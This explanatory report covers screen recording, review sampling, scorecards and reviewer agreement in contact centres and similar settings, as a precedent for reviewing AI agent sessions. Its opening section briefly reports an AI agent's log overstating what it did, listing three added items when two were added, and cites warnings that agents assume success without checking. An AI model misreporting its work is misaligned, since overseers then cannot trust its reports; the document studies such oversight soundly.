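# Screen recording of human and robotic desktop work as a precedent for reviewing AI agent sessions

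## Recording delegated desktop work: terms and four settings

Screen recording captures what a computer display shows while someone works at it, as video or as a series of still images. Organisations use it, often with recordings of calls and messages, to check work that others do for them out of sight. Contact centres, the offices that answer calls and messages for companies and public bodies, record their staff this way. Banks record their traders' conversations, many companies keep logs of the programs that fill in forms for them, and universities record students who sit exams at home. AI systems that operate a computer on their own are a recent addition to the list.

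All of these involve delegated work, or something close to it: a person or machine does a job for someone who does not watch. Watching live takes as long as the job itself, which defeats much of the purpose of handing it over. Summary statistics are quicker to review, but they can mislead. ContactBabel's *The 2026 US Contact Center Decision-Makers' Guide* (2026), an industry survey whose chapter on recording was sponsored by a software vendor, describes a call handler (a person who answers or makes calls in a contact centre) who gets through certain calls very quickly. This looks like good work in the usual statistics, but the recordings may show that the call handler cannot help these customers and passes them on to colleagues.

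A recording lets a checker review work after it is done, choose which part to look at, and replay it. The IRS's *Accounts Management Guide for Managers* (2009), written for the US tax authority's telephone teams, describes a system that captured the employee's voice and screen activity as an "instant replay" of the conversation with the taxpayer. An employee who wanted to discuss a recorded call could ask the manager to listen to it again together.

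A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the cycle. The model receives a screenshot and returns an instruction, such as a left click at certain coordinates or text to type. The customer's software carries out the instruction and sends back the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. The cycle repeats without user input until the model stops requesting actions or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. One response can contain several actions with a single screenshot at the end, so a record of only the images the model received would omit whatever the screen showed in between.

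By then the person who set the task is often doing something else. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve employees of a large technology firm a computer-use agent called Magentic-UI. Eight of them wanted to leave it running while they did other work and review the result when they came back. Software developers who delegate coding behave similarly. Participants in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) discussed review after the run more than any other form of oversight. Staying to watch may not help much, since a long-running agent can produce more activity than its user can follow (*What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, 2026).

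The absent user cannot rely on the agent's account alone to know what happened. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes its actions succeeded without checking the results, and OpenAI tells developers to check the actual outcome as well as the model's final answer. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' trials, the participant believed the agent's execution log, a time-stamped list of the steps a program took and the results it received. The log listed three items added to a restaurant order, but only two had been added to the cart in the browser. A screenshot would have shown the error. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft can store both a replay made of screenshots and a list of actions with their times and screen positions.

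### Four settings

Contact centres are the nearest human precedent, because their recordings often pair the sound of a call with the call handler's screen. Trading desks, where bank staff buy and sell securities for clients or for the bank itself, are a looser precedent, because their records are mostly voice and messages. The European Union's securities regulator, ESMA (2016), expects firms to record internal calls and electronic messages about the handling of orders, but does not mention images of the trader's screen in that guidance. Trading desks are still useful as a precedent because they have long experience of deciding, under legal pressure, which records to examine.

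A software robot is a program that follows fixed steps through the same screens a person would use, for example to copy invoice numbers from an email into an accounting system. This is called robotic process automation, or RPA. On the surface, it is the closest match to a computer-use agent, but a person writes the robot's steps in advance, while the agent works out its own. Remote exams are the weakest example of delegated work. Candidates work for themselves, so nobody has delegated the exam to them in the ordinary sense, but the institution has to vouch for an exam when none of its staff were in the room.

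| Setting | What the recording holds | Whose work it covers | What prompts a review | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact centres | Call audio, often with the matching screen; sometimes work after the call, email and web chat | Call handlers | A regular quota for each call handler, a complaint or dispute, or a search by speech-analysis software | Supervisors, quality staff, compliance staff |
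| Trading desks | Telephone calls and electronic messages about orders and transactions; screen images are not the main record | Traders and sales staff | Periodic checks weighted towards higher risk, an alert, or a specific suspicion | Compliance and risk staff, sometimes internal audit |
| Software robots | Execution logs, sometimes with screenshots | The program, and indirectly the people who built it | An exception or a failed run | The team that operates or maintains the robots |
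| Remote exams | Webcam video, sound and the exam screen | Candidates | An automatic mark on the recording, or a note from a live supervisor | Exam supervisors, then teaching staff or an exam board |

The meaning of "fault" varies by row. A call handler gives wrong advice or is rude, a trader manipulates a price, and a candidate cheats. A robot has no motive and goes wrong because its instructions were bad or an application it uses changed.

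The settings also differ in what triggers a review. Contact centres and trading desks review some sessions on a schedule, whether or not anything seems wrong. Reviews of software robots tend to start from an exception, an event that stops the robot or sends an item to a person because a rule or an application failed. A robot that enters the wrong amount but runs without interruption raises no exception, so its session may not be reviewed.

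### Recorded, reviewed and noticed

Whether recording reveals a fault depends on three quantities that people often conflate. The capture rate is the share of sessions that the organisation records. A session is one bounded piece of work, such as a call, a robot run, an exam or an agent task. The review rate is the share of recorded sessions that a person or a program examines afterwards. The third quantity is the chance that a reviewer who opens a faulty session notices the fault.

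Organisations find the capture rate the easiest setting to raise. In ContactBabel's survey, 72% of the centres that record calls record all of them. Recording everything makes sense because, as ESMA says of trading desks, nobody can tell at the start of a conversation whether it will end in a transaction. But a reported capture rate can be too high, because sessions that never pass through the recorder are easily left out of the count. The FSA's *Taping* (2010), a consultation paper from the UK's financial regulator at the time, warned that staff could move a conversation from a recorded desk line to an unrecorded mobile phone.

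Suppose a contact centre handles 10,000 calls a month, and 50 of them contain a serious fault, such as advice that will cost the customer money. The centre records every call, a capture rate of 100%, but its reviewers only have time for 100 randomly chosen calls, a review rate of 1%. On average, they review one faulty call every two months. If they notice the fault in 60% of the faulty calls they review, they find an average of three faults in ten months, out of 500. A better recorder would not raise that number, because every call is already captured. Doubling the reviewers' hours would raise it to six.

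The true rate may be lower than six out of ten. In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked twelve people to imagine returning to a task the agent had finished and to judge whether its answer was right. They could consult the agent's full record, including screenshots, throughout. They recognized wrong answers between 39% and 65% of the time, depending on which of three summaries they saw first. They did worst with a flowchart of the agent's steps and best with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the steps had looked reasonable. The sample was small and the tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is shaky. It is harder to dismiss the finding that people missed many errors even with the full record available.

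Two-thirds of the answers in that study were wrong, and participants knew to look for errors. Working reviewers see errors far less often. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) argues that repeated success makes it harder for users to stay mentally engaged with what an agent does, and its own preliminary study of twelve people found that attention often lapses without the user noticing.

How the centre chooses its 100 calls also matters. Random sampling gives every call a known probability of selection. The sample then gives a fair picture of all the calls, but reviewers spend most of their time on calls where nothing went wrong. ContactBabel objects that a small random sample is unlikely to include the best or worst calls, which a centre learns most from.

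Risk-based sampling takes more sessions from the people, products or events that seem most likely to go wrong. ESMA wants investment firms to consider, among other things, how much they trade on their own account, what kind of clients they serve and what is happening in the market for particular securities. The method finds more problems when the firm judges risk well, but the firm learns little about the sessions it considered low-risk and left out. An organisation can use both methods, or come close to doing so. In 2009, IRS managers had to carry out at least two evaluative reviews of each employee a month and consider more depending on the employee's performance and training. A separate sample of calls was used to measure quality and did not affect individual ratings.

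Software can also choose which sessions to review. A flag is an automatic mark on a session to show that it may need review; banks call it an alert. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that contain a fault, and recall is the share of faulty sessions that the software flags. In the same imaginary centre, suppose a program scans all 10,000 recordings and flags 400, of which 40 are faulty. Its precision is 10% and its recall is 80%, since it flagged 40 of the 50 faulty calls. Reviewers who open all 400 and again notice six faults in ten will find 24 a month instead of 0.3, but they do four times the work and spend nine-tenths of it on false alarms. A false alarm wastes a few minutes in a contact centre, but in an exam it puts an honest candidate under suspicion.

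A review rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether people or software did the reviewing. In the example, a program examined 100% of the calls and people examined 4%, and a seller of such software could truthfully advertise the higher figure. Recall is also harder to measure than precision. Reviewers can measure precision from the flagged sessions they already open, but recall also depends on faults in sessions that nobody opened.

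### What a recording is for

Organisations record work for several reasons. One is detection, which means finding faults or misconduct by examining the record. Another is coaching, in which a supervisor plays back a call to show the call handler what went well or badly. ContactBabel reports that most centres with such systems use them for training as well as for quality checks. A recording can also serve as proof in a dispute about what a client ordered or what a company promised. Some organisations record because the law requires it. According to the recital of the EU directive that ESMA quotes, records should both prove the terms of clients' orders and help to detect behaviour that may amount to market abuse.

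Deterrence is the fall in misconduct that occurs because people expect to be checked. In a cost-benefit analysis, the FSA argued that recording conversations on trading desks would reduce insider trading, because recordings raise the probability of successful enforcement and so lower the expected value of exploiting private information. This is a prediction from economic theory rather than a measurement.

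These purposes put different demands on a recording system. Proof in a dispute requires a capture rate close to 100% but almost no routine review, because the complaint identifies the session to check. The recording must still exist when the complaint arrives. The IRS normally erased its recordings within 45 days and reserved them for monitoring performance, which is long enough for coaching but too short for a dispute that starts three months later. The UK's rules for traders at about the same time required recordings to be kept for six months. Microsoft's preview documentation gives seven days as the default retention period for its detailed logs of agent sessions, although customers can extend it indefinitely.

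Coaching needs a few sessions from each person and a reviewer who can teach, so a low review rate does it little harm. Deterrence depends on how likely people think a check is and what they think would follow, so in principle it can work even where reviewers open very few recordings. It cannot work on a software robot, which runs the same steps whether or not anyone will look. A firm may meet a duty to keep records without learning anything from them, which is presumably why ESMA also expects regular monitoring.

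In ContactBabel's survey, 65% of managers called their quality reviews very effective for evaluating call handlers and their training needs, and 12% said the same about supplying insight to the rest of the organisation. These are managers' opinions of their own systems, but they suggest that the same recordings and reviewers can serve one purpose far better than another.

From the outside, successful deterrence is especially hard to tell apart from failed detection. If a bank's reviewers find no misconduct all year, its traders may be behaving because they expect to be checked, or the reviewers may be missing misconduct.

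## How contact centres record screens, choose calls and score them

Telling those two cases apart requires knowing what reviewers look at and how well they judge it. Contact centres have an established routine for both, which starts when the telephone system connects a call.

### From the call to the stored file

A recorder can capture every call, capture calls according to a schedule or business rule, or start when a call handler or another program tells it to. In ContactBabel's US survey of 207 managers, 96% use call recording. ContactBabel's *The 2026 UK Contact Centre Decision-Makers' Guide* (2026), a survey of 215 managers, found the same percentage. Among centres that record calls, 72% in the US and 67% in the UK record all of them. About two-thirds of the others in each country decide by the type of call. They may leave out calls to the personnel department, for example, or outbound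 calls to US states where both parties must agree to a recording, so reviewers cannot sample those calls.

Audio comes from the telephone system and screen images come from a program on the call handler's computer, so the playback software has to line them up in time. The University of Wisconsin's survey centre, which does computer-assisted telephone interviewing (CATI), assembled such a system from free programs. Klein's *Inter-Rater Reliability Training Exercises for CATI Supervisors* describes how a screen-sharing tool recorded the interviewer's display and a media player showed it together with the audio. Commercial products do the same in one package, and many keep recording through after-call work.

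After-call work is what the call handler does after the customer hangs up, such as writing notes, issuing a refund or changing an address. A recorder that stops when the call ends misses this work, and audio alone would not capture a wrong amount typed into a refund form. Screen recordings can also clear a call handler of blame. Forty seconds of silence may suggest that the handler did not know the answer, when the screen would show a page that failed to load. Such delays are probably common. *Making Call Center Jobs Better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020) reports a survey of about 2,100 unionised US call handlers, of whom 86% complained of slow technology and 80% of frequent crashes or malfunctions.

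The share of contact centres that record screens is harder to establish than the share that record calls. ContactBabel's chapters on recording describe screen recording but give no separate figure for its use. Cracked Labs' *Data at Work*, a study of workplace software, treats full call recording as a normal feature and reports that vendors also offer screen recording. The best independent figure comes from Doellgast and O'Brady, 79% of whose respondents said their employer monitored them through screen grabs or shots, compared with 98% for voice recordings. The share reporting screen grabs ranged from 62% at one employer to 88% at another.

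The 79% figure comes from a December 2017 survey of a single union's members, and the replies came from roughly 5% of the workforce concerned. A "screen grab" may be an occasional still image rather than a continuous video of the call, and workers can be wrong about what their employer collects. Still, the figure suggests that screen capture was already common in large American centres, though less common than audio recording.

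Some centres must record calls under rules from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older people. Its *Updates to Pub. 100-09, Chapter 6 Beneficiary and Provider Communications Manual* (2023) covers companies that answer questions about Medicare from doctors and hospitals. Each company must record audio and video for at least 30% of the incoming calls its call handlers take, including those they take at home. The manual does not define "video", but it presumably means the screen, since the rule concerns quality-monitoring systems of the kind that record screens.

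The system then stores the file with its metadata: the time and length of the call, who took it, which number the customer dialled and perhaps the outcome. In *A Short Summary of Performance Evaluation for Employees*, a statistical consulting note for a centre that supported medical devices, Jing (2010) treats this information as easy to get because a computer collects it automatically. Finding out what the two people said takes more work, because an inspector has to listen to the whole call. Most methods of choosing calls therefore use the metadata to decide which ones inspectors should listen to.

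In the US survey, 80% of centres keep recordings offsite. CMS requires all recordings to be kept for 90 days. Those that its own reviewers score must be kept until 150 days after the end of the contract year, which gives companies time to contest a score.

### How many calls reviewers hear

Few centres have the staff to keep up with what they record. In the US survey, 73% of managers said they lacked time to analyse the data, and 38% called this a major problem. In the UK, 90% had the problem and about 40% called it major. Team leaders and managers do much of the listening. Among large UK centres, 78% also have a dedicated quality team, and 64% have compliance staff who evaluate calls.

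Published figures for reviews per call handler come mostly from people who sell monitoring software or work in the trade. Verint's *QM Assessments* (2013) is a vendor's blog post, and AgentTech (2026), another vendor, advises centres that fall under CMS rules. *Determining the Right Number of Calls Analysed*, on the trade website Call Centre Helper, collects answers from people who run centres or review calls. Two academic sources provide a check on these figures. *Summarizing Behaviour*, by Danieli, Balamurali and colleagues, gives a typical range in passing, and Doellgast and O'Brady asked call handlers directly.

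| Source | Whose figure | Reviews per call handler |
|---|---|---|
| Verint | Software vendor | About 8 a month, fewer for experienced staff with good scores |
| AgentTech | Software vendor | 5 to 10 a week in the first 90 days, then 2 to 4 a month |
| Call Centre Helper | Managers and quality staff | Typically 4 to 8 a month; some answers of 10, 15 and 50 to 60 |
| Danieli and colleagues | University researchers | Often only 2 to 10 a month |
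| Doellgast and O'Brady | Call handlers | At least one a week for 40% of respondents; one a month or fewer for 19% |

The usual answer is four to eight reviews a month, and the workers' survey is broadly consistent with that. The 41% of respondents not shown in the last row reported being listened to several times a month. They could only report the listening they knew about, so the true number may be higher. Call Centre Helper's article also mentions a survey in which the most common answer, from 36% of respondents, was more than ten a month. One contributor to the article had never heard a good reason for any particular number, and suspected that managers count reviews because counting them is easy.

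Even several reviews a month cover only a small share of a worker's calls. Doellgast and O'Brady's respondents took 33 calls a day on average, or about 700 in a month of 21 working days, so four to eight reviews cover between 0.6% and 1.2% of them. At one employer, staff took 58 short calls a day, and 62% of them said someone listened to their calls once a month or less, which is below one call in a thousand. Verint says in a post that eight reviews are too few to rate one person reliably, but it has an interest in saying so because it sells software for reviewing hundreds of calls.

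The high answers raise a different doubt, about whether reviewers listen to whole calls. One of Call Centre Helper's contributors, the only quality reviewer in a 50-seat centre, analyses 15 calls a month for each call handler. If each seat has one handler, that is 750 calls a month, or about 36 every working day. In Doellgast and O'Brady's survey, the most common call length was 10 to 15 minutes, and 36 calls of that length would take six to nine hours to play. The contributor's calls may be much shorter, or the contributor may skip through them. Centres that report the same number of reviews can therefore differ greatly in how much of the calls their reviewers heard.

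### Which calls get picked

*Monitor Quality* (Beres, 2012), a US government guide to running contact centres, describes the traditional method as scoring a random sample of each call handler's calls and reporting the average scores monthly. It adds that most centres evaluate only a very small percentage of their calls.

Even a random sample can mislead if the centre takes the same number of calls from everyone. A person who handles 24 long calls a day then counts as much towards the centre's average as one who handles 58 short calls, which gives long calls too much weight. Jing points out that calls may also score differently on Mondays and Thursdays, or in the morning and afternoon. If a supervisor does all the month's reviews in one sitting, using calls from that day, the sample represents only that day. Jing recommends using past scores to find out which of these factors matter, spreading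 the sample across them, and adjusting the scores before comparing people.

Jing also suggests that, with so few reviews, a centre should favour calls likely to score near the person's average. This would make the average more accurate, but it would also steer reviewers away from the worst calls, which a centre could learn a lot from.

Supervisors can sort recordings by length instead. Very short calls can reveal where an employee cut off a customer or passed them to a colleague. Very long calls can reveal difficult problems and slow computers, so choosing them puts the employees who get the hardest customers under the most scrutiny. Reviewers with a quota to fill are tempted to choose short calls, because a three-minute call takes a tenth as long to review as a thirty-minute one.

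Some centres choose calls by outcome. One contributor to Call Centre Helper used to assess 85% of all completed sales calls, found this daunting, and now assesses four successful and four unsuccessful sales calls per call handler each week. Comparing the two groups may show what good sellers do differently. But if one call in ten ends in a sale, successful calls make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the handler's sales calls, so an unweighted average of the scores does not represent the handler's sales calls as a whole.

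Complaints are the easiest way to find bad calls, because the customer has already identified them. However, they lead only to faults that a customer noticed and bothered to report. Someone who received wrong advice from a pleasant call handler may find out months later or never, so complaints will over-represent rudeness compared with error.

The most widely recommended rule is to concentrate on new staff. CMS encourages companies to monitor trainees heavily when they leave the classroom, before they take calls without a mentor. AgentTech's numbers work out to about ten times as many reviews for a newcomer as for an established colleague. Jing also expects the quality of junior workers' calls to vary more, so a fair estimate needs a larger sample. But because beginners are overrepresented, the average of all reviewed calls makes the centre look worse than it is. The rule also leaves experienced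 staff almost unmonitored because of old scores that were based on a handful of calls.

Who selects the calls matters as much as the selection rule, because a centre that chooses its own calls can choose flattering ones. CMS guards against this by giving an independent contractor remote access to each company's monitoring system. The company must make recordings available within two business days, and the pool must contain at least five calls per call handler each month, though the outside reviewers need not score them all. A company that records only the 30% minimum still has some influence over which calls are available for selection.

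### What the scorecard asks

A scorecard is a list of weighted questions that a reviewer uses to grade a session. *Monitor Quality* explains how to build one: define a successful interaction, choose measurable signs of it, weight each criterion, decide how to score it, and test the form before using it. Scorecards vary in length. The medical-device centre that Jing advised used a 30-point checklist, while the Wisconsin survey centre had six main criteria, each scored on a five-point scale from "excellent" to "unacceptable".

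*Audit Tool for Call Handlers Utilising Odyssey TeleAssess* (2015), which the UK government released, is an example of a review form for medical call handlers. The Odyssey TeleAssess software guides them through a patient's symptoms. The first group of items covers whether the call handler introduced themselves and the service, took the patient's details correctly, established who was calling, asked the reason for the call, and considered whether the patient needed emergency help. When somebody rings on another person's behalf, the call handler must also find out whether the patient is present and awake. The reviewer answers yes or no to each item and can add a comment.

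The next group covers how the call handler navigates the software, including its search function. A reviewer with only the audio could check the greeting but would have to guess at the search. A screen recording is useful for items like these, which are similar to what someone would check in a computer-use agent's work, such as whether it opened the right record and picked the right option from the list.

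Weights turn the answers into a total, which can hide a serious fault. Suppose a scorecard gives 40 points for a correct answer, 25 for manners, 20 for checking the caller's identity and 15 for the opening and closing. A call handler who does everything else well but reads out a patient's details without checking who is calling scores 80 out of 100, which many people would call a good mark. Designers therefore add items that fail the whole call, whatever the other answers. This is harsh when few calls are scored, because someone with three scores of 90 and one such failure, counted as zero, averages 67.5 for the month.

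Medicare's scorecard rates each area separately instead of giving a single total. CMS's *Quality Call Monitoring Tool*, an older description of the scorecard, marked privacy as pass or fail and graded "customer skills" and "knowledge skills" on a scale, with a separate target for each of the three. Under the 2023 rules, at least 93% of the calls monitored in a quarter must score "Yes" in each area. A company that does well on customer skills in 99% of calls but breaks the privacy rules in 10% therefore misses the standard. Because the standard applies to quarterly totals, a single bad call counts less heavily than it would on a scorecard where one item can fail the whole call.

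The standards behind a scorecard can also change. SECAmb, an NHS ambulance trust, audits staff who assess patients by telephone. Its procedure, *Telephone Triage Audit Practice Development* (2024), bases these audits on the licences of the triage software, training guidance and the trust's own policies and bulletins. The trust reserves the right to change the procedure quickly when the licence requires it. Scores from before and after such a change are hard to compare, even if the same reviewer gave them.

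Most scorecards were developed for conversations, and managers have much less confidence in reviews of other work. In ContactBabel's US survey, 40% of managers rated their reviews of inbound calls very effective. For back-office work, such as processing forms, the figure was 15%, and 35% called the reviews ineffective. In the UK survey, 30% of centres had back-office work but did not review it. Of all the work a contact centre does, back-office work most resembles the tasks people give to computer-use agents, because it is desktop work without a customer on the line.

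### Whether reviewers agree

Danieli and colleagues tested whether different reviewers would give the same call the same score. They used eight professional quality supervisors from one of Europe's largest contact-centre companies. Three of them scored the same 288 calls to the Paris public transport authority, and five scored the same 300 calls to an Italian computer help desk. The supervisors worked from audio and transcripts and did not see the agents' screens. They marked each of eleven or twelve items as pass, fail or not applicable.

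The study reports agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that allows for luck. It takes the agreement that reviewers actually reached, subtracts the agreement chance alone would produce, and divides the result by the most they could have gained over chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The supervisors scored the Italian calls in two batches, and the table gives the results for the second, which they scored under stricter conditions. A call counts as failed if most reviewers failed it.

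| Item | Kappa, French calls | Failed, of 288 | Kappa, Italian calls | Failed, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the opening procedure | 1.00 | 2 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Follows the closing script | 0.54 | 3 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Is polite and proactive | 0.65 | 2 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Gives information clearly | 0.44 | 4 | 0.19 | 4 |
| Listens actively, asks relevant questions | 0.08 | 11 | 0.12 | 7 |
| Shows ability to listen | 0.25 | 12 | 0.08 | 1 |
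| Uses positive words | −0.13 | 67 | 0.15 | 29 |

Reviewers agreed fairly well on whether somebody followed a procedure but poorly on whether somebody listened. The French-speaking group agreed less often than chance would predict on "positive words". Nearly a quarter of the calls failed on that item, far more than on any other.

Reviewers can agree on most calls and still have a low kappa when, as here, almost every call passes almost every item. If two reviewers each fail 4% of calls at random, without listening, they will give the same answer on 92% of calls, nearly always a pass, but their kappa will be about zero. A kappa of 0.08 can therefore mean that reviewers agree on most calls but disagree about which few should fail, and those are the calls a centre is trying to find.

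For the same reason, some of the high values are less impressive than they look. In the Italian calls, a majority of reviewers never failed anyone on the closing script, and their kappa of 0.94 came largely from agreeing on the six calls where the item did not apply. The perfect score for the French opening procedure rests on two failed calls.

Danieli and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to questions that ask several things at once, and recommend splitting them. For example, a reviewer scoring "Listens actively and asks relevant questions" has to choose between yes and no even if the call handler did only one of the two. Splitting may help, though "ability to listen" is already a single question and did no better. Danieli and colleagues also noticed that reviewers might agree that a call had gone wrong but fail it on different items, so the call handler would get different advice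 depending on who reviewed the call.

Individual reviewers were much steadier. Two of them rescored 60 calls without seeing their earlier marks. Their consistency, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.93 for calls they had first scored up to 40 days before and 0.80 for calls from 41 to 90 days before. This statistic cannot be compared directly with kappa, and the many easy passes will have raised it. Even so, each reviewer seems to have a fairly stable standard that differs from other reviewers' standards.

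Calibration is meant to bring those standards together so that scores are comparable. Several reviewers score the same session and settle their differences. Klein's slides describe the Wisconsin centre's plan to do this every quarter with its 15 reviewers. To show where they differ, the reviewers first score a recorded interview alone, with sound and screen, and don't discuss it until everyone has finished. A supervisor then picks another recording for the whole group to watch, and the reviewers again score it separately before discussing each criterion. After that they work in pairs on live interviews, agreeing on a score before the interviewer hears it. The quarter ends with a second solo exercise to check whether their scores have moved closer.

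The group session takes several hours for a single interview, and some people keep quiet in front of their colleagues. Pairs hear a wider range of interviews, but the two may come to agree with each other and not with anyone else. Klein reports that the supervisors liked the scheme but gives no figures for agreement before or after, so it is unclear whether it worked. In the Italian results, kappa for the opening procedure rose from 0.31 to 0.66 between the first batch and the stricter second one, while kappa for ability to listen fell from 0.50 to 0.08. This is partial evidence that tighter conditions may improve the scoring of rules without doing much for the scoring of manner.

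Calibration can also do no more than make reviewers agree with whoever leads the session. If that supervisor misjudges what customers need, fifteen people will misjudge it in the same way. As a simpler safeguard, ContactBabel suggests that other supervisors or quality staff re-check scored calls.

### What happens to the score

Ideally the score is used to coach the call handler, but 80% of the US managers said they lacked the time or resources to coach and train, slightly more than said they lacked time for analysis. *Monitor Quality* says reviewers should distinguish a person's failings from faults in the process or scorecard, and pass those faults to whoever can fix them.

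In Doellgast and O'Brady's survey of workers, 69% agreed that monitoring served mainly to discipline them and 32% that it helped them develop their skills. A quarter had received formal discipline in the past year. Across the employers surveyed, more reviewing did not bring better coaching. At the employer where most staff heard about a review once a month or less, 71% said that their supervisor gave helpful feedback, against 54% overall. That employer also gave its staff more freedom and training that they rated more highly, so the less frequent reviews may explain little of the difference.

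Review scores are less closely tied to pay. About two-thirds of respondents were eligible for some form of performance pay, but for 47% the individual part came to less than 1% of their earnings. Respondents said products sold and customer satisfaction counted most, so a reviewer's score probably affects most workers' pay only indirectly, if at all.

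## The arithmetic of sampling and flagging

Contact centres usually score four to eight calls per handler a month. How much such a small sample can reveal depends on how common a fault is, how the centre picked the calls, and how often the reviewer notices the fault. A few formulas relate these quantities, and they also apply to traders' phone calls and recorded exams.

### The chance of finding a fault

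Suppose a share p of someone's sessions contain a certain fault. A session picked at random is clean with probability 1 − p, and n sessions picked at random are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case the reviewer opens at least one faulty session:

chance of at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a call handler gives wrong advice on 2% of calls, five random reviews have a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.98^5) of including at least one of those calls. A 95% chance requires 149 reviews, which would take about two and a half years at five a month.

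FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a table the US food-safety inspectorate uses to plan its sampling, is based on the same formula. As a shortcut, it divides 3 by the fault rate to get the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. Detecting a fault present in 1% of items takes about 300 samples, and detecting one present in 0.1% takes about 3,000.

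The formula assumes that a reviewer who opens a session notices any fault in it. If reviewers notice only a share s of faults, p becomes p × s. With s at 80%, five reviews have a 7.7% chance of catching a fault that occurs in 2% of sessions, instead of 9.6%.

| Share of sessions with the fault | Chance that five reviews include one | Reviews for a 95% chance | Reviews for a 95% chance if reviewers notice 80% |
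|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 | 74 |
| 2% | 9.6% | 149 | 186 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

Reviewers probably notice a smaller share of faults as faults become rarer. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, review experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a luggage scan. Merely making targets rarer can raise the share that people miss from 10% to between 30% and 40%, mainly because people demand more evidence before they report one. Their ability to see the target hardly changes. The size of the effect may not carry over to listening to calls, which is a different task, but checking a screen recording is closer to searching images. A centre can measure s by slipping sessions with known faults into the review queue.

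The formula can also be solved for the highest fault rate consistent with a run of clean reviews. At the usual 95% level, five clean reviews are consistent with faults in up to 45% of the person's calls, and 300 clean reviews with faults in up to about 1%. Auditors call this discovery sampling. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling*, a report from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, says that clients often balk at sample sizes like 300.

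A small centre needs nearly as many reviews as a large one to catch the same error rate. Levine (2015), in *Statistical Sampling Applied to Electronic Discovery*, a guide for lawyers who search large document collections, calculates that catching a 1% error rate with 95% confidence takes a sample of 277 from a collection of 2,000 documents and 298 from one of 100,000.

### Averages for a team and for one person

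Estimating how often a fault occurs is a different job from catching one. The usual measure of the estimate's accuracy is its standard error, the typical distance between the rate in a random sample and the true rate. For n reviews out of N sessions it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) × √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1))

The true rate lies within about two standard errors of the estimate 95% of the time, provided the sample is not too small.

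Suppose a centre has 100 call handlers who each take 700 calls a month, and handlers skip a required step on 20% of calls. Reviewers score five calls per handler, 500 in all. The standard error for the team is 1.8 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall between 16.5% and 23.5%. That is precise enough to see whether the centre is getting better or worse from year to year.

For one handler with five reviews, the standard error is 18 points, ten times as large. Two standard errors either side of 20% would run from below zero to 55%, so it is easier to count the possible results. Suppose each of the 100 handlers skips the step on exactly 20% of calls. In a typical month, about 33 of them will have no faults in their five reviews and about six will have three or more. A manager who ranks them will see a third of the staff with perfect scores and a handful failing most of their reviewed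 calls, even though all the handlers are equally good.

The second square root in the formula corrects for a small population. It shrinks the error when reviewers have heard a large share of the calls, and it reaches zero when they have heard all of them. Five calls out of 700 give a correction of 0.997, which lowers the error by only 0.3%. Reviewers would have to hear half of the handler's calls for this term to cut the error by about 30%. At ordinary review rates, then, accuracy depends on the number of calls reviewers hear and hardly at all on the percentage.

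Verint used a formula with the same correction to work out how many reviews one person needs:

n = n₀ ÷ (1 + (n₀ − 1) ÷ N), where n₀ = z² × 0.25 ÷ d²

Here d is the margin of error, z is 1.64 for 90% confidence and 1.96 for 95%, and 0.25 is the largest value that p(1 − p) can take. For a handler with 1,400 calls a month, Verint calculates 65 reviews. It treats the confidence level and the margin of error as a single choice, but they are separate. Sixty-five reviews give a margin of 10 points either way at 90% confidence, while a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence would require 302 reviews.

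Sampling error affects scores out of 100 as it does fault rates. *Call Center QA Sampling*, by Voxjar, which sells software for scoring every call, assumes that one person's scores vary from call to call with a standard deviation of 12 points. With eight reviews, a handler who averages 80 could have a true average from 70 to 90. The whole team's average, from 630 reviews, is accurate to about a point. Comparing two months is harder still because both averages contain error. At eight reviews a month, a change of less than about 13 points could be chance, so a real five-point gain from coaching would usually go undetected. The 12-point figure is Voxjar's guess, but any centre can replace it with one from its own scores.

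The plus-or-minus method does not work for rare faults, even with a large sample. In Levine's example, three of 385 sampled documents are relevant, or 0.78%. The standard margin for that sample size is 5 points, which would put the lower limit below zero. An exact method gives a range from 0.17% to 2.32%.

### Choosing risky sessions and correcting for it

Suppose a centre handles 10,000 calls a month and 100 of them contain a serious fault. New staff take 1,000 calls, 60 of them faulty, and experienced staff take 9,000, 40 of them faulty. Reviewers have time for 100 calls. If they choose all 100 at random, they will open one faulty call on average. If they choose 80 at random from new staff and 20 from experienced staff, they will open 4.9 on average.

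However, extra reviews of new staff distort the average, and here the measured fault rate is 4.9% when the true rate is 1%. If the centre switched to this kind of sampling mid-year, its reported fault rate would jump although nobody's work had changed.

To repair the estimate, the centre divides each reviewed call by its chance of selection, so that each call stands for the calls nobody heard:

estimated faulty sessions = sum, over the faulty sessions found, of 1 ÷ (chance of selection)

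Each call by a new handler had an 80 in 1,000 chance of being sampled, so each sampled call stands for 12.5 calls. Calls by experienced handlers had a 20 in 9,000 chance, so each sampled one stands for 450. On average, reviewers find 4.8 faults in the new handlers' sampled calls and about 0.09 in the experienced handlers'. The estimated total is therefore 4.8 × 12.5 + 0.09 × 450, or about 100, which matches the true number.

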